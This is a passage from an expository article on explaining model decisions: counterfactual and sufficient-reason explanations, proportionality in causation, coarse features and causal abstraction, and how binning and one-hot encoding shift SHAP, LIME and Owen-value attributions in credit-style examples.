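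Laugel and colleagues report that the risk of unjustified counterfactuals was high on several datasets, and that most methods do not distinguish justified counterfactuals from unjustified ones. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) attributes such faults to models that overfit their data or generalise too far. The test suits tables with few features, needs the training data, and can miss small pockets if it generates too few cases. It also depends on a measure of distance, so rescaling a feature may change the result.

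An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the model. If an applicant's altered file falls in a pocket, the bank would grant the loan. Asher and colleagues, who adopt a version of the same requirement, separate explanations of the model from explanations of what the model is meant to predict. An auditor looking for faults in the model should keep counterfactuals that fall in pockets, but someone advising applicants about creditworthiness should leave them out.

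When Asher and colleagues suggest that badly chosen features could cause high counts, they cite Dube (2018), *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*. Dube treats an image of *n* pixels as a point in a space with *n* dimensions, and asks how close a random image in a class is to the edge of that class's region. If the region is a ball of radius *R*, the average distance to the edge is *R*/(*n* + 1). The share of images whose distance from the edge is at most a fraction α of the radius is

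1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

With α at 1%, this share is about 10% for ten features, 92% for 256 and over 99.99% for 1,000. In other shapes of the same volume, points are even closer to the edge on average. So for images with many pixels, a tiny change is enough to alter almost any decision.

This supports only part of what Asher and colleagues suggest. It gives a reason to distrust explanations in terms of pixels, but Dube doesn't count minimal changes or flips, and being close to an edge doesn't imply that there are many of either. For example, a straight line from inside a ball to outside crosses the surface exactly once, however many dimensions the ball has. Dube also notes that real images of one kind of object vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the results for ever larger *n* may not apply to such images.

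Dube's proposed remedy resembles a move to high-level features. A network would first recognise small parts, such as a cat's eyes and ears, and then check whether they fit together as a cat. But Dube offers this as a hypothesis about how networks should learn, and does not test it experimentally or discuss which features an explanation should use.

There is also evidence that a model's fragility depends on its error rate as well as the number of features. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a simple artificial dataset with many dimensions and proved a limit on the average distance to the nearest error. The limit depends on the model's error rate but not on the type of model. On that dataset, a model could be less fragile with the same features if it made fewer errors.

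### Keeping the features and widening their values

Some explanations don't apply to other cases only because they state a value too precisely. "The patient is 1.825 metres tall" applies to hardly anyone else, while "the patient is between 1.75 and 1.84 metres tall" applies to many people. If the wider range still guarantees the decision, we can use it to make the explanation more general without changing the features.

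In *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, Ji and Darwiche (2023) define a kind of reason that can include other feature values that would have led to the same decision. In their example, Susan is at least 55, is overweight and has blood type A, and a classifier judges her susceptible to a disease. The ordinary sufficient reason for this decision is "at least 55, with blood type A". The *general* sufficient reason is "at least 55, with blood type A or B", because the classifier would have made the same decision if she had type B.

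The same idea makes minimal changes more precise. One minimal change for Susan is to alter both her weight class and her blood type, but only three of the six ways to do this change the decision. A general necessary reason gives the new values that are certain to change the decision. For example, it changes if she is no longer overweight and her blood type is O.

Darwiche gives a numerical example, in which a decision tree says yes to a person aged 42 with a body mass index (BMI) of 28. The tree divides age into three ranges and BMI into four, which makes twelve combinations. In terms of the person's own ranges, the only sufficient reason is "at least 40, with a BMI from 27 to just under 30", and it covers one combination. Widening it gives two reasons:

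- at least 18, with a BMI of at least 27
- at least 40, with a BMI of at least 25

Together they cover five of the six combinations that get a yes.

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) gives a procedure for widening a sufficient reason one feature at a time. For a feature such as colour, the procedure tries adding each of the other values, and keeps a value if the explanation still guarantees the decision. For a numerical feature, it moves the upper and lower limits outwards as far as they can go without breaking the guarantee. The order in which features are widened can change the result. In Darwiche's example, widening age first gives the first of the two reasons, and widening BMI first gives the second.

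In one example from Izza and colleagues, a student's final score is the higher of the mark for an optional project and a weighted average of the marks for a quiz (30%), an exam (60%) and homework (10%). All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score from 7 to just under 9 earns a B. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in homework and 8 for the project gets a B. "Quiz 5 and project 8" is a sufficient reason, because the project guarantees a score of at least 7 and the low quiz mark keeps the average below 9. Working in steps of 0.2, Izza and colleagues widen this to a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8, so the explanation covers 340 pairs of marks instead of one.

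The experiments tested the procedure on random forests of 100 trees trained on 38 public datasets. A forest compares each number with a limited set of thresholds and treats all values between two neighbouring thresholds alike, so the procedure can add a whole interval at a time. It widened explanations on all but three datasets and took 7.11 seconds on average. It added an average of 149 values or intervals on the German credit dataset, but only 1.7 on the Lending dataset. These counts don't measure coverage, because a forest with many thresholds has many narrow intervals to add.

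Widening a reason to allow more values of a feature cannot help when the feature is yes/no. Adding the only other value would mean that the feature no longer matters, and a sufficient reason contains no such features. Ji and Darwiche therefore find that general and ordinary reasons are identical when every feature has two values. Izza and colleagues could widen nothing on three datasets, all of which consist of yes/no features. Rewriting all features as yes/no features, as Asher and colleagues do to simplify their definitions, thus rules out widening.

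Widening does not reduce overdetermination either. Izza and colleagues prove that it leaves unchanged which sets of features form explanations, so a decision with 50 sufficient reasons still has 50 afterwards. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) divides counterfactual explanations into necessary and sufficient reasons, and notes that the sufficient ones always exist but can be numerous, especially when features have many possible values. Both kinds are generally intractable to compute, except in restricted settings such as yes/no features.

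### An order for the checks

Trying these remedies in turn can help show whether the cause is dependent features, a complicated rule or an irregular model, because each responds differently to them. Recoding the features and training a new model should come last, because it may change the model's decisions as well as how they are described. This order follows from the definitions and small examples, and has not been tested on real models.

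1. **Recount under constraints.** List the features that follow from others, check explanations only against possible cases, and then remove every explanation that a broader one subsumes. Don't stop after excluding the impossible cases, since that step alone can raise the count from 1 to 925. If the final count is much lower than the original one, the features overlapped, and the remaining explanations show which to use.

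2. **Widen the values.** Measure how many new cases each explanation covers before and after widening. If coverage rises a lot, the explanations were too exact, and the features may be good enough. The number of explanations will not fall, so a decision with too many of them still needs the remaining checks. Skip this step if all the features are yes/no.

3. **Drop unrealistic cases.** Constraints exclude impossible cases, but many possible ones are still unlike anything in the data. Remove the minimal changes that lead to unjustified cases, and count flips only along sequences of realistic cases. If the counts fall sharply, the model is probably irregular. As a further check, train the same kind of model again with a different random seed. Accidental pockets should move or disappear, while the conditions of a real rule should mostly stay.

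4. **Recode and refit.** First describe the cases in higher-level features without changing the model. This works if the model's decision depends on the low-level features only through the new ones, as it did for the bank that merely counted good months. If the number of explanations then falls, the old features were too low-level. If the new features don't determine the model's decisions, train a new model on them. Also train a new model on the old features, since retraining alone may change the counts. Compare the two on cases where they agree. If the model with new features is about as accurate and has clearly lower counts, the old features were at least part of the problem. If the counts are similar, the rule itself probably has many sufficient conditions, and a complete reason will help more than another set of features.

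## How coarse a feature can be before it stops explaining the decision

Higher-level features can leave out details that made no difference to the decision, but a feature that is too coarse groups together cases that the model decides differently. Philosophers have argued for more than thirty years about how coarse an explanation should be, mostly using an example about a pigeon.

### The case for leaving out detail

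In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets. Somebody shows her a scarlet target, and she pecks. We could say she pecked because the target was red or because it was scarlet. Yablo prefers "red", because she would have pecked at a crimson target too. He calls a cause *proportional* to its effect if it includes enough detail to account for the effect and no more.

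*Proportionality in Causation, Part I* sets out his definition, which compares a cause with more specific and more general versions of itself. A cause *screens off* a more specific one if the effect would still have happened with the first but without the second. Being red screens off being scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. Being coloured does not screen off being red, because she would not have pecked at a green target. A proportional cause screens off every more specific version of itself and is not screened off by any more general version.

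The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes Michael Strevens's procedure for removing detail from an explanation. The procedure starts with a full physical account of how an event came about. We then remove every statement not needed to guarantee the event, and replace others with weaker statements that still guarantee it. If a rock broke a window, most details of the impact drop out, because they affected how the window broke but not whether it did. This closely resembles finding a sufficient reason and then widening the range of values it allows.

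James Woodward treats proportionality as a matter of degree. In *Proportionality* (2021), Woodward argues that a causal claim can imply a dependence that doesn't exist or omit one that does. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, "she pecked because the target had some colour or other" has the first fault, and "she pecked because the target was scarlet" has the second, because it omits the other shades of red.

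A claim that omits something can still be true. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagine a quantity that equals 6 when another quantity is either 3 or 22. If the second quantity was 3, it seems wrong to deny that this value caused the first to equal 6 just because 22 would have had the same effect. Woodward agrees, and according to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, in his later work he holds that proportionality permits coarse variables but does not require them.

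### Why a preference for coarse features can go too far

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's criteria do not favour high-level variables by themselves. A causal explanation contrasts what happened with an alternative, but "scarlet" alone does not specify the alternative. She therefore compares "red rather than not red" with "scarlet rather than cyan". In both pairs, Sophie the pigeon pecks at the first and not at the second. Woodward's earlier criterion required only this match between the values of the cause and the values of the effect, so it favours neither pair.

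A stricter criterion would also require the variable to cover every way the effect might have come about. Red is better by this criterion than the scarlet–cyan pair, which omits crimson and green. But if Sophie would also have pecked when somebody fed her, tickled her chin or stimulated part of her brain, then a variable that combines red with these other causes covers even more, and is better still. Ecologists may explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. Under the stricter criterion, they would have to cite a single variable that combines foxes with floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes.

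Franklin-Hall also considers a preference for causal relationships that depend on few background conditions. This doesn't help, because we can write the conditions into the variable. The variable then lists all the complete circumstances in which Sophie would peck, but we learn almost nothing from it about why she pecked this time. Similarly, a lender could tell every refused applicant "you did not meet our conditions", but that wouldn't help any of them.

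Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that the step from scarlet to red loses nothing, but the step from red to the long list loses information. Changing the target to cyan also changes it to a colour other than red, so "red rather than not red" contains everything in "scarlet rather than cyan", and more. We learn from "red" that changing the colour alone would have stopped Sophie from pecking. We learn from the list only that removing all the causes would have stopped her, because the list leaves open whether somebody was also tickling her. Blanchard's explanation for the difference is that shades exclude one another, whereas colour and tickling can vary independently.

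Woodward replies by appealing to how scientists choose variables. According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, he recommends variables that a single intervention can set, and separate variables for causes that can be changed independently and work through different pathways. Strevens excludes mixed lists by requiring *cohesion*, which means the processes behind an explanation must be similar in terms of fundamental physics. He would not combine rocks and sonic booms in one explanation, even though both break windows.

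None of these replies gives a mechanical rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts that physics provides an objective standard of similarity, as well as Angela Potochnik's objection that ecologists readily apply the same predator–prey equations to very different animals. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* notes that Woodward's principles need precise criteria for what counts as one intervention or one pathway, and that Blanchard's approach may treat many ordinary causes as mixed lists. Yearly income seems to be one such cause, because each month's pay can vary independently.

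Explanations of a model's decision may only need to meet a more modest requirement, that someone who knows the file can work out from the coarse feature which changes would have altered the decision. An applicant told that she had "fewer than eight good months" can count her good months and see how many more she needed, but she can't work out what would have changed the decision from "You did not meet our conditions".

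### When the same total has different effects

Merging features can also make an explanation false. The standard example comes from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, who asked in 2004 what effect total cholesterol has on heart disease. In the example, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. A total of 200 could be 150 LDL and 50 HDL, or 120 LDL and 80 HDL, and the first is more dangerous. "Setting total cholesterol to 200" therefore has no single effect. The same example appears in the introduction to *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a short guide to when high-level variables have a clear causal meaning in terms of low-level ones.

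This suggests a test for coarse features. A coarse feature is safe if, for each of its values, every low-level way of realising that value leads to the same decision. Let *x* be the low-level description of a case, *f*(*x*) the model's decision and *t*(*x*) the coarse description, which may consist of one feature or several. The test is:

if *t*(*x*) = *t*(*x′*), then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x′*)

A coarse description still explains the decision if anyone who knows it can predict the decision without seeing the details. This means there is a function *g* with *f*(*x*) = *g*(*t*(*x*)) for every possible case *x*, where *f*(*x*) is the decision and *t*(*x*) is the coarse description. The number of good months meets this condition for a bank that only required eight of them.

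Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues proposed a closely related condition for images, in a method called *causal feature learning*. They wanted to find out what in an image causes a certain behaviour when the image is given only as pixels. For example, a red traffic light in a camera image causes a self-driving car to stop. They put two images in the same group under this condition:

*x*₁ ~ *x*₂ if and only if P(*y* | do(*x*₁)) = P(*y* | do(*x*₂)) for every behaviour *y*

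Here "do" means that somebody sets the pixels to these values rather than observing them. Two images belong together exactly when each behaviour is as likely after showing one image as after showing the other. If the model always gives the same decision for the same input, setting the pixels means running the model on that image, and the condition becomes *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂).

The words "if and only if" combine the safety test, that images in one group must have the same effect, with a demand for the largest possible groups, which puts all images with the same effect together. For a yes/no decision, this leaves only two groups, "yes" and "no", so the coarse feature is the decision itself. Franklin-Hall found the same overshooting. Someone choosing features for an explanation should therefore keep the safety test but not insist on the largest groups.

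Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern give a more general condition for *causal abstraction*, which also applies when features affect one another. Let *L* be a low-level causal model and *H* a high-level one. The function τ translates low-level states into high-level states, and ω translates alterations in the same way. For every permitted alteration *i* and all background conditions, we need:

τ(*L* after alteration *i*) = *H* after alteration ω(*i*)

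Altering the details and then summarising them must give the same result as summarising them first and then altering the summary. Total cholesterol fails this test, because two alterations that both set the total to 200 can lead to different risks. If the only effect we care about is a model's decision, the condition reduces to *f*(*x*) = *g*(*t*(*x*)), meaning that the summary *t*(*x*) must be enough to determine the decision *f*(*x*). The condition is stricter if, for example, a new job would change both an applicant's income and her savings, because the high-level model must also predict the savings.

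### Eight good months, including the last

Suppose the bank that requires eight good months out of twelve also requires the most recent month to be good. Of the 495 possible files with exactly eight good months, the bank approves the 330 in which the last month is good and refuses the other 165. The explanation "she had eight good months" therefore fits the bank's decision in only two-thirds of these files.

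| Good months | Possible files | Loans granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 3,302 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 495 | 330 | 67% |
| 9 | 220 | 165 | 75% |
| 10 | 66 | 55 | 83% |
| 11 | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The number of good months fails the test at 8, 9, 10 and 11, but an overall accuracy figure would not show this. The rule "everyone with at least eight good months gets the loan" agrees with the model on 94% of the 4,096 files, mainly because most files have too few good months for a loan. It is wrong for one in three files with exactly eight.

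These shares are calculated as if every file were equally likely, but in practice some files are more common than others. Of two applicants with eight good months and four bad ones, the bank may refuse the one who lost her job four months ago, because her bad months are the latest, and lend to the one who found a job eight months ago. After a wave of layoffs, the bank might refuse nearly everyone with eight good months. As with cholesterol, the apparent effect of the total depends on how people usually reach it, so a share measured in one population may not hold in another.

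One can run the test on a real model by generating many low-level files with the same coarse description and comparing the decisions. Past applications alone are not enough because, as with the platypus, what holds throughout a sample may fail outside it. A single disagreement shows that the feature is unsafe. With exactly eight good months, ten random files would all get the same decision less than 2% of the time, so the problem is easy to find. Agreement is weaker evidence, because even if 300 random files all get the same decision, up to about 1% of files with that description could still get the other one, at 95% confidence.

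When a feature fails, comparing the files that got different decisions can show what is missing. Here, every refused file with eight good months has a bad last month, and every granted one has a good last month. Two features, "at least eight good months" and "good last month", therefore pass the test, but they overlap. An applicant with seven good months and a bad last month would have to change both features to get the loan, but making the last month good would change both at once.

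A better pair is "at least seven good months among the first eleven" and "good last month". The bank grants the loan exactly when both are true, and each can change without the other. The same applicant now has one minimal change, to her last month, which is also the most useful thing to tell her. This follows Woodward's advice to use separate variables for things one can change independently. "Good month" is also coarse, since it groups all pay above some limit, so it needs the same test if the model receives the exact amounts.

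### Scoring factors that the user chooses

Many useful features fail a test that allows no exceptions, so it helps to measure how badly they fail. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) presents LENS, a method that scores explanatory terms proposed by the user. LENS needs the model, a set of *factors*, an order of preference among them, and a *context*, which is a probability distribution over the cases to compare. A factor is any statement that is true or false of a case, and it may use information that the model never receives.

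For a factor *c* and a decision *y*, they define two scores:

- **Probability of sufficiency:** P(*f* = *y* | *c*), the share of cases with the factor that get the decision.
- **Probability of necessity:** P(*c* | *f* = *y*), the share of cases with the decision that have the factor.

Watson and colleagues compare these scores to the precision and recall of a classifier that uses the factor to predict the decision. The next table gives both scores for loans granted by the bank that requires a good last month, assuming all 4,096 files are equally likely.

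| Factor | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve months good | 100% | 0.2% |
| Exactly eight good months | 67% | 59% |
| At least eight good months | 71% | 100% |
| Good last month | 27% | 100% |
| At least eight good months, including the last | 100% | 100% |

"All twelve months good" guarantees the loan but covers only one of the 562 successful files, so it is too specific. "Good last month" is true of every successful applicant but also of many unsuccessful ones, so it is too general. The two scores correspond roughly to Woodward's two faults. Low necessity means the factor omits other ways to get the loan, and low sufficiency means it also applies to people who would not get the loan. Only the last factor has neither fault, but it restates the bank's whole rule.

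LENS first sets a threshold for sufficiency, such as 90%. It then goes through the factors in order of preference, such as fewest conditions first. It keeps each factor that reaches the threshold, unless it has already kept one that the user prefers. Finally, it reports what share of the cases with that decision the kept factors together cover. A higher threshold excludes more factors, which lowers this share.

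Watson and colleagues compared LENS with the anchor method on 100 cases from the German credit dataset, with a threshold of 90%. The anchors fell short of the threshold in 14% of cases, while the factors from LENS always reached it. But LENS checks every combination of features, so it suits cases described by a moderate number of them. The level of the features therefore has to be chosen for practical reasons as well as for clarity.

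A test of LENS on spam used ten easily recognised features of each email, including the sender, the recipient, the subject and the first sentence. Ten features have only 1,023 combinations. LENS looked for the smallest sets of features whose replacement would make a neural network accept a spam email as genuine. For some emails, replacing the sender and the first sentence was enough.

However, "replace the first sentence" is ambiguous, just as "set total cholesterol to 200" is. Some replacement sentences may get the email accepted and others may not, so the sufficiency score depends on which emails supply the replacements. Those emails should therefore be described alongside the score. Sufficiency scores, like comparisons of coverage, can only be used to rank candidates that somebody has already proposed. Watson and colleagues write that if the data have no reasonably small and intelligible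 description, explanations added after training are unlikely to help much.

LENS separates the features that an explanation names from the new values it suggests. Some counterfactual methods give an applicant several answers about the same features, such as "because you are not 91 and retired" and "because you are not 44 and a teacher". LENS combines these into "because of your age and occupation" and adds the smallest change to those two features that would alter the decision. The applicant gets one general reason and one concrete example instead of a list of examples.

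### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American law limits how general a lender's reasons may be. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal ones. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. Both statements are true of everyone refused on those grounds, but they only restate the decision.

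A reason can name something about the applicant and still be too broad. In a 2023 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator responsible for these rules, discussed an algorithm that refuses people because of their profession. It wrote that "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender treats profession as a sign of future income. It also objected to "purchasing history" as a reason for cutting a credit limit and expected the lender to name the particular behaviour.

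The Act itself requires specific reasons, so lenders must give them in 2026 even if the Bureau withdraws its circular, which only interprets the law. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, which rules out sending her hundreds of minimal changes. If she had eight good months and then a bad one, "insufficient income" would probably be too broad by the Bureau's standard. "Low pay in the most recent month" would still be short and would name the fact that led to the refusal.

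## Binning, grouping and encoding the features of a table

Before giving a table to a model, an engineer usually changes some of its columns. The engineer may replace exact ages with age ranges (*binning*), merge rare categories, or turn a column such as job type into several yes/no columns. Engineers usually make these choices for accuracy or convenience, but each can change which feature ranks first in an explanation. The effect is easiest to calculate for attributions based on Shapley values, which have an exact definition.

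### How Shapley values divide a decision

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the *Shapley value* in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP applies it to a model by treating the features as players. Let *N* be the set of all features, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when we know only the features in the set *S*. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

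φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*N*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*N*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. The last bracket is the change in the average output when we learn feature *i* after the features in *S*. The fraction before it is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The values of all the features add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output.

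Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, imagine four loan applicants. The model refuses Ann, who is 30 and has a bachelor's degree. It approves Bob (40, bachelor's degree), Cat (50, high school) and Dan (40, master's degree). Suppose these four are the only cases, and count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The average output is then ¾. It is 0 if we know only that the applicant is 30, ½ if we know only that she has a bachelor's degree, and 0 if we know both. We can learn two features in two orders, so each order has a weight of ½:

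- Age: ½ × [(0 − ¾) + (0 − ½)] = −0.625
- Education: ½ × [(½ − ¾) + (0 − 0)] = −0.125

Together these account for the whole drop from ¾ to 0, and age is responsible for five-sixths of it.

A table with 12 features has 4,096 sets *S*, so software often uses only a sample of them. It also tends to keep the known values and fill in the rest from other people's rows, rather than look for people who share the known values. This can produce people who could not exist. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) gives the example of a 17-year-old with a doctorate.

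### Where a bin begins and ends

Suppose the explanation describes age only as "under 50" or "50 and over", while the model and its decisions stay the same. Ann, Bob and Dan are all under 50, so knowing only Ann's age range gives an average output of ⅔. Only Bob shares both her age range and her degree, so knowing both gives ½. The table compares this grouping with the exact ages and with a boundary at 35.

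| Age described as | Value for age | Value for education |
|---|---|---|
| Exact age | −0.625 | −0.125 |
| Under 35, or 35 and over | −0.625 | −0.125 |
| Under 50, or 50 and over | −0.042 | −0.208 |

The boundary at 35 changes nothing, but the boundary at 50 makes age look almost irrelevant. The boundary at 50 fails the test for coarse features because it gives Ann and Bob the same description, although they got different decisions. Because that description no longer determines that Ann is refused, the two values in the last row add up to only −0.25. A bin of any width is harmless if it passes the test.

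Hwang and colleagues tested the effect on data from a 2018 US census survey of Virginia. Their main task was to predict from eight features which of 46,144 people earned more than $50,000. They used XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the results of many decision trees, and explained its predictions with SHAP. They divided age into different numbers of bins, either of equal width or with about the same number of people in each. For race, they compared four categories (White, Black, Asian and other) with several ways of merging them, such as one category against all the rest.

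In some of the experiments, a new model was trained each time the data was recoded. Age became more important on average as the number of bins rose. For some people, its rank among the features changed by as much as 20 places, and where it had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. Reducing race to one category against the rest lowered its average importance, whichever category was singled out. When the categories were "Asian" and "everyone else", however, race became more important for the few people whose most important feature it was.

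A model trained on coarse ages may really use age less, so these results don't show that the explanations were wrong. The table had only eight features, so a change of 20 places is possible only if the ranking separately counts several columns made from the same feature.

In other experiments, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and recoded only the data given to the explainer. When they divided age into 12 equally wide bins and replaced each age with the median of its bin, age fell from first to fifth in importance in the explanation for one person. The explanations before and after binning both added up to the model's prediction. Someone could use this to hide a model's use of age or race, so they recommend that audits also examine how the data were prepared.

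We can't tell from one person's result how common such changes are. Patel held a random forest of 200 trees fixed and explained its predictions for 120 people from an older US census dataset. The explainer received either exact ages or the midpoints of three, five or ten bins. SHAP and LIME both involve random sampling, so Patel also measured how much the results varied between runs of the same explanation.

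Under the six binnings, the typical change in the SHAP value for age was between 2.4 and 59 times the variation between repeated runs, but even the largest of these changes was only about 5% of the total attribution. LIME's weight for age changed by more than the variation between runs in only two of the binnings, both with three bins. The order of the features was much more stable than the sizes of their values. For the typical person, the top three features were the same under every binning, although with three equally wide bins, age moved by at least one place in the SHAP ranking for 80% of people.

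Checking the model's predictions would not have revealed these changes. At most 5.8% of people got a different predicted class. Depending on the binning, 45% to 94% kept the same class but had an unusually large change in the SHAP value for age.

Patel also proved that binning the input to a fixed model has the same effect on SHAP as binning both the case and the comparison data and then explaining the original model. With three bins holding equal numbers of people, for example, the model treats everyone aged 44 to 90 as if they were 67. Keeping the model fixed therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation method, because binning also changes the input that describes the person. The study covers one feature, one dataset and one type of model, so the sizes of the effects may differ elsewhere.

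### Yes/no features made from bins

By default, LIME divides each numerical feature into four bins with equal numbers of cases, even if the model receives exact numbers. It then records only whether each varied case falls in the same bin as the case being explained. Sokol and Flach show that this second step can discard information that the bins had captured.

Suppose a model approves everyone aged 25 or over, and the bins are under 25, 25 to 39, 40 to 59, and 60 and over. One bin boundary matches the model's threshold exactly, but for an applicant of 30 the yes/no feature is "aged 25 to 39". A "no" can mean someone under 25, whom the model refuses, or someone of 40 or over, whom it approves, so the feature doesn't show that the decision changes at 25.

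LIME's weighted sum then depends on which cases it happens to sample. If this is the only feature and all cases count equally, its weight is the approval rate inside the bin minus the approval rate outside it. For the same applicant and model, the weight is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if one in five of the sampled cases outside the bin is under 25, and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if four in five are.

Sokol and Flach show that for any two yes-or-no features, the weights depend only on how many sampled cases have each combination of values and on the model's average prediction for each combination. Two very different sets of bins can therefore lead to the same weights, and better bins may not lead to a better explanation. Counting nearby cases more heavily, as LIME does, changes the effective number of cases in each combination, but the weights still depend on these numbers and averages.

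The usual measure of LIME's quality doesn't reveal the problem either. When Patel turned the default binning back on, the median fit of LIME's weighted sums rose from 0.545 to 0.623 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sums fitted better because they described age ranges instead of exact ages.

Sokol and Flach recommend training a decision tree on the model's predictions and using its boundaries as the bins. A tree repeatedly divides the cases at the point that best separates different predictions, so in the example it would split at 25 and stop. They also suggest taking the explanation from the tree itself instead of fitting a weighted sum. A tree can keep the under-25s separate from the over-40s and represent combinations of ranges.

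Sokol and Flach compared trees with quartile bins on four public datasets by measuring how mixed the outcomes were within each region, or combination of ranges. On a dataset of house prices, a tree with 80 regions did better than quartile bins with 441. On a diabetes dataset, the figures were 224 and 428. The comparison favours trees, because Sokol and Flach scored the trees on the same data they had used to build them. They also used the true outcomes in place of a model's predictions. Still, the results support the point that bins chosen without regard to the outcome need many more regions.

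Fitting a separate tree around each case makes explanations harder to compare. One applicant's tree might split at 25 and another's at 27, even though the same model was used for both applications. Sokol and Flach accept this because they want each explanation to be accurate near its own case. For explanations that also hold for other cases, it makes more sense to fit one tree to the model's predictions on the whole dataset and use its boundaries for everyone. Rounding the boundaries to familiar numbers may help readers, but it can also put different decisions in the same bin, so the bins should be checked again afterward.

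### One feature in several columns

Many models accept only numbers, so engineers often replace a column of categories with a yes/no column for each category, which is called *one-hot encoding*. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a non-smoker described by two columns, "smoker = yes" (0) and "smoker = no" (1). If a model predicts a low risk of lung cancer, the explanation may list both columns as important reasons, or it may rank one high and the other low even though they contain the same information.

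One-hot encoding can also create alternative sufficient reasons. Suppose a bank lends to everyone with a high income and a permanent job, and to no one else. The other job types are temporary work and self-employment. If job type is a single feature, a successful applicant has one sufficient reason, "high income and permanent job". If job type is split into three yes/no columns, "high income, not temporary and not self-employed" also guarantees the loan, provided we count only cases where exactly one column is "yes". Both reasons cover the same people, so the decision is overdetermined only because of the encoding.

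Carrillo, Cantú and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, faced this problem with a model that estimates household income. Social workers in Costa Rica use the explanations to help assess who is poor. Carrillo and colleagues call explanations in terms of one-hot columns "useless for humans" and suggest either calculating an effect for each column and adding up the effects, or altering the original answer and then redoing the encoding. The second method also avoids creating households with no value or two values for the same question.

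*Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) shows that the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's columns generally differs from the value the original feature would have as a single player. Adding up the columns' values is common practice, however, and Hwang and colleagues do it for race.

The bank can illustrate the difference. Suppose it has fifteen applicants, five with each type of job, and two of every five have a high income. Only two of the fifteen get the loan. For one of those two, the average outputs are:

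- 2/15 if we know nothing
- 1/3 if we know the high income
- 2/5 if we know the permanent job
- 1 if we know both

With job type as a single feature, the Shapley values are:

- Income: ½ × [(1/3 − 2/15) + (1 − 2/5)] = 0.40
- Job type: ½ × [(2/5 − 2/15) + (1 − 1/3)] = 0.47

With three columns for job type, there are four players and 24 orders. Some engineers also leave out one of these columns, since the other two determine it. The table shows the results, and in the last three rows the results for the job columns are added up.

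| How job type enters the calculation | Income | Job type |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Three columns | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Two columns, without "self-employed" | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Two columns, without "permanent" | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Income is less important than job type in three of the rows and more important in the other, although all of them describe the same bank, applicants and decision. Income comes second in half of the orders when there is one job feature, but when there are three job columns, at least one of them comes before income in three-quarters of the orders. A high income makes more difference once we have reason to think the job is permanent, so income's average contribution is higher with three columns.

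Amoukou and colleagues prove that treating all the job columns as one player restores the values in the first row. They also prove that rescaling a feature doesn't change its Shapley value, so the problem comes from splitting a feature into several players.

The difference between the two calculations is large enough to matter in practice. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, trained a random forest on census data with four categorical features: marital status, type of employer, race and education. They compared the two calculations for 5,000 people, and the order of the features differed for 10% of them. In an artificial example, even the sign of a feature's Shapley value depended on the encoding.

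*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a simple way to avoid the problem, which is to treat the encoding step as part of the model. SHAP then varies the original columns, and the software encodes them again before each prediction. Each original feature is one player, so there are no separate attributions of encoded columns to add up.

### Groups of related features

The same question arises for different features that belong together. A model that detects fraud may use a mismatched location, a foreign internet address and the use of a VPN, all of which describe how somebody logged in. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to handle such a group: treating its members as separate players, treating the whole group as one player, or using the *Owen value*, which keeps the group together but divides its share among the members.

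To calculate a feature's Owen value, we average its contribution over only the orders that keep the members of each group together, whereas for a Shapley value we average over all orders. If the three job columns form a group in the bank example, the Owen values are 0.27 for "permanent", 0.10 for "not temporary" and 0.10 for "not self-employed". They add up to 0.47, which is the value of job type as a single feature. According to *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026), the Owen values of a group's members always add up to the group's Shapley value.

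Naudot and colleagues recommend treating features as separate players for questions about individual signals, treating a group as a single player for questions about the group as a whole, and using the Owen value when both matter. They advise against making a group a single player unless its features form a real unit that people would interpret or remove together. Readers also can't tell from a group's high score whether its features matter individually or only in combination.

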